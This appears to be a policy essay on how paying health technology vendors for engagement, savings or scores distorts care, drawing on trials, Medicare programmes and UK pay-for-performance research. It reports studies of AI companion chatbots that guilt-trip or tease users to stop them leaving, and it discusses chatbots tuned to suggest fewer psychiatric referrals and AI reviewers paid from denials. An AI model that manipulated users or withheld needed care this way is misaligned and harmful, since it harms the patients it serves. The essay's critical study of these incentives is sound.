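In 2024, the inspector general of the US health department examined Medicare billing for remote monitoring in *Additional Oversight of Remote Patient Monitoring in Medicare Is Needed*. Payments grew from $15 million in 2019 to $311 million in 2022. The service is supposed to have three parts: setting up the device and teaching the patient to use it, supplying it, and using the readings to manage treatment. About 43% of monitored patients did not receive all three, and 12% had no treatment management. These figures come from claims, so some practices may have done work they didn't bill for. But it seems unlikely that so many would fail to bill for treatment management, since it pays the most of the three.

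Trials suggest that self-monitoring lowers blood pressure mainly when patients also get support. *Self-monitoring of blood pressure in hypertension* (Tucker, Sheppard and colleagues, 2017) combined individual patient data from 25 randomized trials. After a year, people who measured their own blood pressure with no added support had a systolic pressure only 1 point lower than people receiving usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. With intensive support, the reduction was 6.1 points. A payer that counts days of readings would see equally good engagement in both groups.

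In July 2026, CMS proposed a different remedy. Starting in January 2027, Medicare would pay for remote monitoring only when the practice's own employed clinical staff did the work (Physicians Practice, *CMS proposes to end Medicare payment for outsourced remote monitoring*, 2026). *Proposed CMS CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule Rule Tightens RPM Requirements* (Holland & Hart) links the proposal to the inspector general's reports, which *Why CMS Is Trying to Ban Third-Party Remote Patient Monitoring* (MedCity News) says flagged widespread fraud. After an outcry from the virtual care industry, CMS delayed the change until January 2029 (Vaidya, *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*, 2026).

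Employed staff may be more likely than a contractor to know the patient and pass a worrying reading to the doctor. But the proposal changes who may count the days, and a practice could still collect the device fee for two days of readings that nobody uses. Wicklund (2025) reported in *RPM Reimbursement* that a large private payer had already planned a blunter approach, limiting coverage of remote monitoring to two uses.

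### Why active users do better anyway

Supporters of paying for engagement reasonably argue that a treatment can't work if nobody uses it, and that people abandon health apps very quickly. In *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps*, Baumel, Muench and colleagues (2019) looked at 93 popular apps and found that the median app had kept only about 3% of its users after 30 days. Few of those who left can have recovered in that time. Use is also easy to verify, can be measured immediately, and is more within the vendor's control than a patient's mood.

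Patients have to use a product to benefit from it, but vendors often also show that their most active users improve the most. That would happen even if the product did nothing. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, and half are organized and have good support at home. Of those 500, 60% will get better with or without the app, and 80% use it regularly. Of the other 500, 30% will get better with or without the app, and 20% use it regularly.

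| | Active users | Inactive users |
|---|---|---|
| From the better-supported half | 400 | 100 |
| From the other half | 100 | 400 |
| Number who get better | 270 | 180 |
| Share who get better | 54% | 36% |

The app appears to raise the recovery rate by half, although it has no effect on anyone. If the vendor persuades every inactive user to log in, engagement will reach 100%, but the number who get better will still be 450.

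The best-known real example is the Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial begun in the 1960s that gave men who had survived a heart attack either a cholesterol drug or a placebo. One of the drugs, clofibrate, did not reduce deaths. About 20% of the men taking it died within five years, compared with about 21% on placebo. In 1980 the researchers published *Influence of Adherence to Treatment and Response of Cholesterol on Mortality in the Coronary Drug Project*, which separated the men who took at least 80% of their capsules from those who took fewer.

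| Share who died within five years | Took at least 80% | Took less than 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15% | 25% |
| Placebo | 15% | 28% |

The lower death rate among men who took clofibrate properly (first row) was not due to the drug, because men who faithfully took capsules with no active drug did just as well (second row). Men who keep to a prescription probably differ from other men in other ways too. They may smoke less, have milder disease or be well enough to manage a daily routine.

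The researchers tried to correct for this by adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start, but a large gap remained among the men on placebo, about 16% against 26%. Murray and Hernán (2016) reanalyzed the data with modern methods in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*. By also accounting for changes in the men's health during the trial, they reduced the gap to about 2.5 percentage points, which could have been chance. So statistical adjustment can work, but here it required data from repeated medical examinations, which a vendor with a log of app sessions won't have. Without such data, a chart of outcomes by level of use is very weak evidence about the product's effect.

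### Trials that raised engagement

A better test is to increase some people's use at random and see whether their health improves. Titov, Dear and colleagues (2013) did this in *Improving Adherence and Clinical Outcomes in Self-Guided Internet Treatment for Anxiety and Depression*, offering an online therapy course with or without automated emails that encouraged people to keep going. With the emails, 58% finished the course, compared with 35% without them. Yet average symptoms improved by similar amounts in both groups, although people who began with more severe symptoms improved more if they received the emails.

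Finishing the course may still help patients despite this result. If finishing lowered a patient's PHQ-9 score by an extra 4 points, raising completion by 23 percentage points would lower the group's average by only about 0.9 points (0.23 × 4). A comparison of about 200 people could easily miss a difference that small. Still, the result means that a payer should expect a big rise in engagement to improve symptoms much less than the gap between active and inactive users would suggest.

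Human support seems to have a similar effect. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2021) pooled 39 trials and estimated that guided courses lowered PHQ-9 scores by 0.8 points more than unguided ones by the end of treatment, but found no clear difference after six or twelve months. Guidance usually keeps people in a course longer, but a guide also offers sympathy and advice, so even this modest benefit may not come from the extra use.

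Vendors can easily increase engagement. In *To Prompt or Not to Prompt?*, Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues (2018) randomly decided each day whether to send notifications to 1,255 users of a health app. People were about 4% more likely to use the app in the 24 hours after a tailored message. The effect is small, but a notification costs almost nothing and a vendor can send one to everybody. Under a contract like Omada's, the most valuable message for the vendor is one that reaches a member just before their last log-ins fall outside the window.

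### Conversations designed to continue

A chatbot can send reminders, and it can also respond when someone tries to leave. Companion apps, which offer an AI character as a friend or partner, give some idea of what happens when a business depends heavily on people using its product.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps responded to goodbye messages, using 200 replies from each app. In five of the apps, about 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there. Some characters made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at a secret or a photo they had been about to share, and some wrote as though the user needed permission to leave. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never used these tactics, so it is possible to build a friendly chatbot without them.

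The researchers then tried the tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective ones increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect. A user who writes back to complain about being pressured is still logged as highly engaged. In a final experiment, the tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

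That last finding suggests a natural limit on manipulation, since a vendor that drives patients away will eventually lose money. The limit depends on what the contract counts. Fees per message or per minute would reward the goodbye tactics immediately. A fee that requires three log-ins in six months gives a vendor no reason to prolong a single conversation, though the vendor still has a reason to keep patients from leaving for good. Payment under the contracts that encourage manipulation least is also the weakest evidence that anyone received treatment.

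Heavy use may also be bad for people in itself, but this is harder to establish. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues, describes a four-week randomized trial that researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 adults in 2025. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and assigned each to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or whatever the participant liked).

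Across all the groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot reported more loneliness, emotional dependence on it and problematic use, and less contact with other people. The assigned conditions had smaller and less consistent effects. For instance, the voice versions seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

The trial randomized the type of chatbot and the topic but not the amount of use. Participants decided for themselves whether to stay longer than five minutes, and lonely people may have had more reason to. The heavy users may therefore have been worse off to begin with, whereas the faithful users in the Coronary Drug Project were healthier to begin with. So the trial does not show that an extra half-hour a day makes someone lonelier. It still raises a problem for engagement contracts, because some of the patients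 who bring in the most money may be those who are doing badly.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the cause in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In randomized trials with 3,532 people, they varied how relationship-seeking a model was. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, but a month of regular use had no discernible benefit for people's psychological or social health. A vendor that compared those versions and kept the most used one would have increased attachment with no discernible benefit to users' health. But these were general conversations with members of the public, and a chatbot that delivers therapy might both create attachment and improve health.

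### When recovery costs the vendor money

When therapy for depression works, the patient usually needs fewer sessions and eventually stops, so a vendor paid for use of its product loses a customer.

Suppose a vendor could offer either of two products. With the better one, 60% of patients recover and leave after four months, and with the worse one 30% do. Everyone else uses the product for a full year. The prices below are invented.

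| | Better product | Worse product |
|---|---|---|
| Average months of use | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Revenue per patient at $30 per active month | $216 | $288 |
| Revenue per patient at $240 per completed course | $240 | $240 |

When the employer pays by the month, the worse product earns a third more. A vendor can end up favoring that product without intending to. If it tests new versions and keeps those with better retention, it may discard one that cures people faster, and its dashboard will show the cured patients as losses. ACCESS has a weaker form of the same problem, since after a patient recovers, a company must keep providing active care to bill for the rest of the year.

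Payment per completed course removes the penalty for recovery if the course is short enough for patients to finish before they leave. But it doesn't reward the better product. When a patient feels well after five of eight sessions, the vendor earns $240 if they click through the other three and nothing if they stop. The vendor can also earn more by making the sessions shorter or favouring patients who look likely to finish. If someone relapses, it can sell them a second course.

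Even so, a course is the better unit for an illness from which people recover, because the payer can set its end in advance. If a patient is well after five sessions, the patient and clinician could agree to stop early, and the payer could count the course as completed. The payer would need to check how often vendors used this option, since they could otherwise report any dropout as an early recovery.

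Monthly payment makes more sense for diabetes or high blood pressure, because a patient who stops taking readings has usually not been cured. Omada reports that members of its diabetes and blood pressure programmes stay active for longer than those in its prevention and weight programme, as one would hope. Back pain is somewhere in between. Hinge expects many members to need its programmes for several years because their pain comes and goes, and it hopes to keep them using the programmes throughout. But it also lets members who have finished treatment keep exercising in a prevention programme, for which it does not charge their employer.

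Employers have some protection because they can decline to renew. Hinge's contracts last three years on average, and a client that sees its staff using an app for years without improving may leave. This only works if the employer measures improvement separately, because the engagement figures in the vendor's report go up when patients fail to recover.

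## Savings on other care: real reductions, illusory ones and withheld treatment

Some contracts, including some of Omada's and Hinge's, hold the vendor accountable for savings as well as product use. Claims records show what other care cost, but the payer has to estimate what it would have cost without the product, and different methods can give very different answers about the same programme. A before-and-after comparison assumes that patients' costs would have stayed the same if they had not joined. A matched comparison uses people who did not join but are similar to those who did in age, illness and past spending. A randomized comparison uses a lottery to decide who is offered the product, then estimates what that group's care would have cost without it from the costs of the people who were not selected.

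### The Camden trial

The Camden Coalition runs a programme in Camden, New Jersey, for people who are repeatedly admitted to hospital. It uses daily hospital data to find these patients and gives them intensive help after they go home, an approach known as hotspotting. The idea is attractive because 5% of Americans account for half of the country's health spending. A 2011 profile in the *New Yorker* made the programme famous, and federal money helped it spread to other cities. The early evidence was a before-and-after study of 36 patients, followed by a matched comparison involving 149 patients at four of the newer sites.

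Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, tested the programme with 800 hospital patients. All had at least two chronic conditions, at least one earlier hospital stay in the previous six months, and at least two further difficulties, such as homelessness, drug use or a long list of medicines. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to the programme and half to usual care. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited the patients in the programme at home an average of 7.6 times, went with them to doctors' appointments and helped them apply for benefits.

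Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the programme's patients were readmitted, compared with 61.7% of the control group. Hospitals received about $18,100 per programme patient and $17,700 per control patient, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Hospital admissions fell about as much in the control group as among the programme's patients. All of the programme's patients had been in hospital in the six months before they enrolled, because that was a condition of joining, and 62% were in hospital in the six months afterwards. Without a control group, this fall of 38 percentage points would have looked like a great success. The fall was regression to the mean, because the programme enrolled people when they were at their worst.

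The apparent saving also depended on which earlier period the analyst chose for comparison. Compared with the period 12 to 18 months before the programme, the chance of a hospital stay had risen by 29 percentage points.

Suppose a vendor ran a programme like this for 1,000 patients. Its contract used the six-month comparison, valued each patient kept out of hospital at $10,000 and gave the vendor 20% of the savings. (The prices are invented.) The contract would credit the vendor with keeping 380 patients out of hospital, and the payer would owe it $760,000, even though the programme made no measurable difference.

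The trial could have missed a reduction of up to about 6 points, so it does not prove that the programme had no effect. Staff also fell short of their plan to visit each patient within five days of the return home and get them to a doctor within seven. They managed both for only 28% of patients, partly because many had no phone or stable housing.

The Coalition's own researchers have since argued that the main analysis hid a benefit. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, reanalysed the same patients and found that greater participation was associated with lower readmission rates after 30 and 90 days. They may be right, but people who take part more tend to differ from people who take part less, as did the men who faithfully took placebo capsules in the Coronary Drug Project. The result therefore depends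 on how well the analysis identified control patients who would have been equally willing to take part. A payer also pays for everyone who enrols, including those who rarely take part.

Some savings of this kind are real. Finkelstein and colleagues cite randomized trials in which other programmes for patients leaving hospital cut readmissions by 15% to 45%. Those patients were mostly older people with less complicated lives. A before-and-after comparison could have made those programmes and Camden's look equally effective.

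### One wellness programme, two answers

Matching is supposed to solve this problem by comparing participants with similar people over the same period. It works if the analyst knows every important difference between people who join and people who don't. Researchers at the University of Illinois tested this condition unusually directly by analysing the same programme twice, once using randomization and once without it.

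*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2020) reports an experiment that enrolled 4,834 university employees and randomly chose 3,300 of them to be offered a wellness programme. The other 1,534 could not take part. The programme consisted of a health screening, an online questionnaire about habits, and classes in subjects such as weight management and tai chi. Those offered it got paid time off to attend, and most could earn cash for completing each step. Of the 3,300, 56% completed the screening and questionnaire.

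The researchers first did what most earlier studies had done, and compared employees who took part with employees who had the offer and didn't. After adjusting for a large set of characteristics recorded at the start, they found that participants' medical spending was $104 a month lower. They then used the lottery. They compared everyone who had the offer with everyone who did not, and scaled up the difference to allow for the people who never took part:

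effect on participants = difference between the two groups ÷ share of the offered group who took part

This time participants' spending was $52 a month higher, with a margin of error that included zero but not a saving of $104.

The participants had been cheaper all along. In the year before the programme began, their medical bills were already $1,384 lower on average than those of the employees who would turn the offer down. They were also more likely to have entered a local running event. The statistical adjustment removed some of this difference but left most of it. (It was a regression and not a matching exercise, but matching relies on the same kind of recorded information and has the same weakness.)

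| Programme | Comparison | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Camden | Same patients, previous 6 months | 38 points fewer with a hospital stay |
| Camden | Same patients, 12–18 months earlier | 29 points more with a hospital stay |
| Camden | Randomized control group | 0.8 points more, could be chance |
| Illinois | Participants and non-participants, adjusted | $104 a month less spending |
| Illinois | Randomized control group | $52 a month more spending, could be chance |

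The programme cost $271 per participant. The saving in the first Illinois analysis was $104 a month, or about $1,250 a year, so a vendor could have advertised a return of $4.60 on every dollar without falsifying anything.

Jones and colleagues still found no significant effect on spending after 30 months, and their first-year results were precise enough to rule out 43 of 55 earlier estimates of how wellness programmes affect health spending. A second randomized trial, at the retailer BJ's, also found no effect on spending after 18 months. Programmes differ, and another group of employees might have benefited. But J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs* reports that 35% of eligible workers took part at BJ's, compared with 56% in Illinois, so healthier workers could have been more likely to join both programmes.

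An employer can save money from a programme that improves nobody's health if it attracts or keeps healthy staff, because the average medical bill falls. Jones and colleagues calculated that raising the share of employees who resembled the participants by 4.3 percentage points would have covered the programme's cost, though they found no sign that the programme affected who stayed. A vendor can achieve the same effect by signing up patients whose care would have cost little anyway.

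### What digital health companies claim to save

PHTI also evaluates digital health products. Its first evaluation, *Digital Diabetes Management Solutions* (2024), reviewed the evidence on eight products, including Omada's and Teladoc's. The main measure was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months. Compared with usual care, products that combined glucose tracking with coaching or remote monitoring lowered HbA1c by 0.23 to 0.60 percentage points. PHTI considers 0.5 points the smallest clinically meaningful difference, and only three of the ten comparative studies reached it.

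PHTI then estimated how much other care this improvement would save, and subtracted the price of the product. Fierce Healthcare's *Diabetes management tools not worth the cost, study finds* gives the results as a change in yearly spending per user:

| | Private insurance | Medicare | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | +$2,002 | +$1,011 | +$723 |
| Coaching and lifestyle change | +$484 | +$513 | +$574 |

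PHTI assumed that the coaching products cost $64 a month, or $768 a year. If users pay for all twelve months, a net increase in spending of $484 implies that the product saved about $280 on other care. So the products probably saved something, but much less than they cost.

Teladoc told Fierce Healthcare that its chronic condition programme saves $180 per participant *per month*, a return of 3.4 to 1, and that the actuarial firm Milliman had validated the estimate. That is more than seven times PHTI's implied figure. Teladoc's programme treats other conditions as well as diabetes, but a gap that large is probably due in large part to the method. An actuary can confirm that a company used suitable data and calculated correctly, but the Illinois researchers' first analysis would also have met that standard.

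The weakness in the companies' clinical claims is more obvious, because they are before-and-after figures for people selected for high readings, as in Camden. Teladoc and Perry Health both said that members who started with an HbA1c of 9% or more had improved by an average of 2.9 points. Some of the improvement is surely real, because people with very high blood sugar often start or change medication, but some of them would have done so without an app.

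The Digital Therapeutics Alliance, a trade group, raised a better objection, that PHTI had predicted savings with a model and excluded published studies of what patients actually spent. This criticism is fair in principle, because PHTI's model counts only savings from better blood sugar and would miss a product that saved money by lowering blood pressure or replacing appointments. Omada made the related point that 70% of its diabetes members join with stable blood sugar and are working on something else. Actual spending is the better measure if the comparison group is sound, but in many studies of spending on wellness programs it was not.

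Virta, which uses a very strict low-carbohydrate diet to try to reverse diabetes, was the one company content with PHTI's assessment. It was also the only one whose approach PHTI recommended for wider use, though PHTI expected higher spending at first and savings only later, for patients who could stick to the diet. Virta's chief medical officer told Fierce Healthcare that ignoring glucose in favour of insurance claims is "taking your eye off the ball".

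These findings date from March 2024, before most of today's AI coaching, and the products may have improved or become cheaper since. Later that year, PHTI assessed virtual physical therapy more favorably, concluding that it could save money where it replaced in-person sessions. Savings from replacement are easier to believe because the payer can see which visits stopped.

PHTI advises payers to put financial guarantees in their contracts and to offer the products to patients with the highest HbA1c. Both suggestions are sensible, but if payers follow both and the guarantee uses a before-and-after comparison, it can credit the product with improvement it didn't cause, because the highest readings tend to fall by themselves.

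### When referring a patient costs money

Even with a better estimate of spending, a payer would not know why spending fell. A patient who stays out of hospital because she is well costs the same as one who stays out because a chatbot told her to wait.

ACCESS does not pay companies a share of savings, but its rule on substitute services penalizes them for care that Medicare has to buy elsewhere. A 70-year-old man might enrol with a PHQ-9 score of 21. After four months with the company's software and an occasional call from a clinician, his score has fallen only to 20 and he has stopped eating properly. He needs a psychiatrist, and CMS requires the company to recognize this and make a good-faith referral to a clinician who has room for him.

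The psychiatrist sees him and bills Medicare for a diagnostic evaluation. CMS lists that evaluation as a substitute service, and it counts against the company if the main diagnosis on the bill is depression or anxiety. The published formula makes no exception for a referral that the company had a duty to make. (Had the psychiatrist billed for bipolar disorder instead, the evaluation would not have counted.)

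If more than 10% of the company's patients have already received a substitute service, this referral can cost it $160, more than the $144 maximum that Medicare pays for the man's year of care. Whether the company actually loses that money depends on its other results, because CMS applies only the larger of its two cuts. For a company with 1,000 patients:

| Patients who meet their targets | Patients with substitute services | Cost of one more referral |
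|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 80 | $0 |
| 50% or more | 150 | $160 |
| 40% | 150 | $0 |
| 40% | 300 | $160 |

In the third row, the company is already losing 20% of its payment for poor outcomes, which is more than it would lose for substitute services. A referral therefore costs it nothing, and it gains $288 if the psychiatrist's treatment gets the man to his targets. In the second row, the company has good outcomes, so one more success gains it nothing and the referral costs it $160. The incentive against outside care is therefore strongest for companies with good outcomes.

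CMS has the rule because, without it, a company could collect its fee, do very little and leave Medicare to pay somebody else for the real treatment. CMS set the 10% allowance because it accepts that some outside care is appropriate and beyond the company's control. The list mostly covers the start of new treatment, so the man's later visits to the psychiatrist do not count. A company can also send a patient back to his regular doctor, whose ordinary appointments are not on the list. That is good care for many patients, but this man's regular doctor may have referred him to the company.

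The rule can reduce referrals even if no manager decides to withhold them. Software that talks to depressed patients needs some threshold for suggesting a psychiatrist, and a company that compares several versions may find that the one that suggests it most readily earns the least. CMS lets companies request their patients' Medicare claims to coordinate care, and those claims also show which patients have been seeing other providers. An auditor can check a questionnaire against a log, but will find it much harder to detect referrals that a chatbot failed to suggest.

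### Paying reviewers from what they refuse

A Medicare experiment called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) links payment to savings much more directly. Medicare pays technology companies a share of the spending they avert by using AI to review doctors' requests for 16 services, including skin substitutes for wounds, electrical nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. The companies do not treat anyone. The experiment began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run through 2031.

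Original Medicare has rarely required approval in advance, so the pilot is a large change for the 6.4 million people it covers. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* (2026) reports that patients have had trouble getting services on time since the pilot began. Kevin Mehta, a health technology consultant quoted there, called the pilot an experiment with "a structurally biased compensation design". A company earns money only when it averts a treatment, so it has a financial incentive to deny approval in every doubtful case.

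When CMS announced WISeR in June 2025, it said that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make every decision to refuse a request, and that the experiment would exclude emergency care and anything else that would be dangerous to delay. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and CMS adjusts the companies' pay for the quality and speed of their reviews. These protections are real, but the clinicians who make the final decision still work for a company that profits from refusals, and the right to resubmit helps a patient less if the doctor gives up after the second attempt.

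There is also real waste to cut. Surgery for arthritic knees has done poorly in trials against sham operations, and refusing a useless operation protects the patient and saves taxpayers money. WISeR would be easy to defend if most refusals were like that. In June 2026 members of the House of Representatives wrote to the head of CMS to demand more data on the programme. Without figures on how many requests the companies refused, and how many of those refusals doctors later overturned, it is hard to judge either the complaints or the savings.

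WISeR's savings will be hard to calculate because, on the day it began, CMS separately cut what it pays for skin substitutes to a flat $127.14 per square centimetre. CMS expects that cut to reduce spending on them by 90%, or nearly $20 billion a year. A before-and-after comparison in the six states would therefore show a large fall in spending even if the reviewers had approved every request.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

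An algorithm can also withhold help when no payment rewards refusing care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that a large teaching hospital used to choose patients for a programme of extra support much like Camden's. The software gave each patient a risk score. Patients in the top 3% entered the selection process automatically, and doctors considered others with fairly high scores.

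The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Need is hard to measure, so they trained the algorithm to predict next year's medical costs instead. This seems reasonable at first because sick people's care generally costs more. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients with their health. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, largely because they received less care. The algorithm correctly predicted these lower costs, but the hospital took them as a sign of better health. The researchers estimated that removing the gap in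 health at each score would have raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers and the algorithm's manufacturer trained a new version to predict a combination of health and cost, and this change of target reduced the measured bias by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, and asked the company either to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule requiring health care organizations to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the tools they use to guide patient care.

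Payment for savings could revive the same error. If a vendor trains its software to find patients whose costs it can reduce, the software will favour people who already use a lot of care, since someone who never sees a doctor has no bills to cut. Helping that person properly would increase spending. For example, a woman with untreated high blood pressure and no regular doctor needs an appointment, blood tests and probably lifelong medication. These might prevent a stroke, but it could be ten years away, long after the contract has ended, so she would count as a loss in the vendor's savings report.

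## What pay-for-performance did for patients

Some doctors and hospitals have worked under pay-for-performance for more than twenty years, long enough to see what happened to their patients. Most schemes changed what clinicians did, or at least what they recorded. Evidence that patients became healthier is much rarer, but there is some.

### Britain's family doctors

In April 2004, the UK's National Health Service introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), one of the world's largest pay-for-performance schemes. It covered general practices, which are mostly small businesses owned by family doctors. Practices were paid for their results on more than 150 indicators, and these payments made up 20% to 25% of their income, a larger share than in most other countries' schemes. The government also used the scheme to raise doctors' incomes, because practices were struggling to recruit.

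The most recent systematic review, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (2025), by Ho, Mercer and colleagues, covers 30 studies. Where the data allowed, they compared each indicator with its own earlier trend, a method called interrupted time series analysis. Suppose 70% of patients with diabetes were having their feet examined when payment began, and the figure had been rising by 3 points a year. Without payment, the expected figures would be 73% after one year and 79% after three. If the actual figures were 79% and 80%, the effect of payment would be 6 points after one year and 1 point after three. A simple before-and-after comparison would put the three-year effect at 10 points.

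These invented figures are close to the real ones. Across all paid indicators, the median gain over the earlier trend was 6.1 percentage points after one year and 0.7 after three years. The table gives the median change for each type of care.

| Type of care | Example | 1 year after payment began | 3 years after payment began | 3 years after payment ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple process | Recording blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −18.0 |
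| Complex process | Screening the eyes of people with diabetes | +24.3 | +10.1 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcome | Getting blood pressure under control | +2.6 | −0.7 | −12.7 |
| Treatment | Flu vaccination | +3.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |
| Care never paid for | Various | 0.0 | −1.9 | – |

The third row is the most relevant to ACCESS, which pays for blood pressure control in its heart and metabolic tracks. Paying for blood pressure control did little to improve it, even with a fifth or more of practices' income at stake.

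The method may underestimate the scheme's effect. It assumes that care would have kept improving at the same rate for three more years, which becomes less plausible as an indicator approaches 100%. Where the trend would have passed 100%, Ho and colleagues made no three-year estimate. Perhaps the earlier improvement was about to end and the payments sustained it. But the pattern was much the same for indicators that were still well below 100%.

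### Care that earned nothing

After three years, care that practices could neglect without losing money was slightly worse than its earlier trend predicted (last row of the table). For simple processes that practices weren't paid for, the shortfall was 4.3 points. In interviews, many practice staff said that doctors were spending part of short appointments on paid questions, which left less time for whatever the patient came about. Patients also reported a small but significant decline in continuity of care, meaning how often they saw the same doctor.

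These figures come from only 19 indicators in a single study, and some evidence suggests the opposite. Practices paid to record risk factors in one group of patients also began recording them more often in patients for whom they were not paid. Ho and colleagues think neglect was probably more widespread than the studies could detect, which is plausible because researchers can only study unpaid care that somebody recorded.

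### Hospital stays and deaths

Good primary care should keep people with some conditions, such as asthma, out of hospital. By QOF's third year, admissions for the conditions of this kind that it covered had fallen by about 8% relative to other admissions. This is the best evidence that QOF improved health, but other government programmes were also trying to reduce these admissions at the time.

The evidence on deaths is less encouraging. Every practice in the UK joined the scheme at once, so there was no untreated part of the country to compare with. In *Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance in primary care on mortality*, Ryan et al. (2016) instead compared the UK with a "synthetic" United Kingdom, which they built by combining data from 27 high-income countries without such a scheme (Thomas, 2016, *Incentives paid to UK doctors to improve health care have little impact*).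 Deaths from the conditions that QOF targeted fell slightly more in the real country than in the synthetic one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Researchers at the University of Manchester compared performance within the UK and also found no link between higher scores and lower death rates for the main conditions in the scheme. The university's *Can performance pay in primary care reduce mortality* (2015) suggests this is partly because many indicators paid for steps such as recording whether a patient smoked and offering help to stop, rather than for getting people to stop. Neither study rules out a small benefit, or one that takes decades to appear.

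### When the payments stopped

In 2014 the health service in England stopped paying for some indicators but kept paying for others. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) tracked 12 of the unpaid indicators and 6 of the paid ones at 2,819 practices with more than 20 million patients. Performance on all 12 unpaid indicators fell in the first year, while performance on the 6 paid ones barely changed.

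The falls varied widely in size. Records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure dropped by 62 percentage points, while thyroid tests for people with an underactive thyroid dropped by 12. Doctors have to type a note to record advice, whereas laboratory results enter the record automatically, so some doctors presumably kept giving advice but stopped recording it. The drop in thyroid tests shows that some care did decline, because a laboratory result requires a test.

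Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016 while England kept it, which made a better experiment because England provided a comparison. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) found that after three years, 10 of 16 indicators were significantly worse in Scotland than the comparison with England predicted. Among people with diabetes, the share with blood pressure below the usual target fell by 12.7 percentage points, while the share meeting a similar limit for long-term blood sugar fell by only 5.0.

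Differences in recording probably explain much of that gap. QOF counts a patient with no recent reading as a failure, so a practice that stops measuring blood pressure will appear to have stopped controlling it. ACCESS treats missing final readings the same way, so a company could raise its success rate by getting more patients to complete their final questionnaires, without improving anyone's treatment.

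### Hospital bonuses in America and England

In the 2000s, Medicare tested hospital bonuses in the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration. Jha, Joynt and colleagues evaluated the programme in a 2012 paper whose abstract appears in The Incidental Economist's *Pay for performance fail, ctd*. They compared the 252 hospitals in the programme with 3,363 others that published their quality scores but earned no bonus for them. They measured deaths within 30 days among more than 6 million patients with conditions such as heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia.

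The researchers found little evidence that the bonuses had reduced deaths. Their study was not a randomized trial, and hospitals that volunteer for a quality programme may differ from others. But volunteers are probably keener than average to improve, which makes the result more discouraging. Epstein, one of the researchers, told the Harvard School of Public Health that the incentives were small and that patient outcomes were not the programme's main focus.

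Bigger bonuses might not have been enough to improve patient outcomes, however. In a passage of their paper posted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, Jha and colleagues cite earlier work in which hospitals eligible for larger bonuses improved more on the recommended steps of care. The researchers looked for the same pattern in patient outcomes and didn't find it.

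England copied the programme in 2008, and its version seemed to do better at first. *Long-term effect of hospital pay for performance on mortality in England* (Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues, 2014) followed up an early fall in deaths from the conditions the scheme covered. An evaluation that ended at 18 months would have made the scheme look successful, but by 42 months the fall had not lasted.

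### Medicare's scores for doctors

Medicare now scores individual clinicians too. Its Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS) combines measures of quality, cost, use of electronic records and efforts to improve care into one score that can raise or lower a clinician's Medicare payments by up to 9%. Nearly 900,000 clinicians had their payments adjusted in 2020, according to *Group Practice Performance in the Second Year of Medicare's Merit-Based Incentive Payment* (Liao, Zhou and Navathe, 2021).

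Paying doctors by score rewards good care only if the scores reflect it. Bond and colleagues tested this by comparing the 2019 scores of 80,246 primary care doctors with the care their patients received. Doctors with low scores did worse on some processes, such as eye examinations, which 56% of their patients with diabetes had, compared with 63% for doctors with high scores. But 19% of the low scorers were in the top fifth of doctors for patient outcomes, and 21% of the high scorers were in the bottom fifth. Both figures would have been about 20% if the scores had been assigned at random.

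Doctors with low MIPS scores were more likely to work in small, independent practices. In *Is MIPS missing the mark*, Bond told Medical Economics that the scores may reflect "doctors' ability to keep up with MIPS paperwork" more than their clinical performance.

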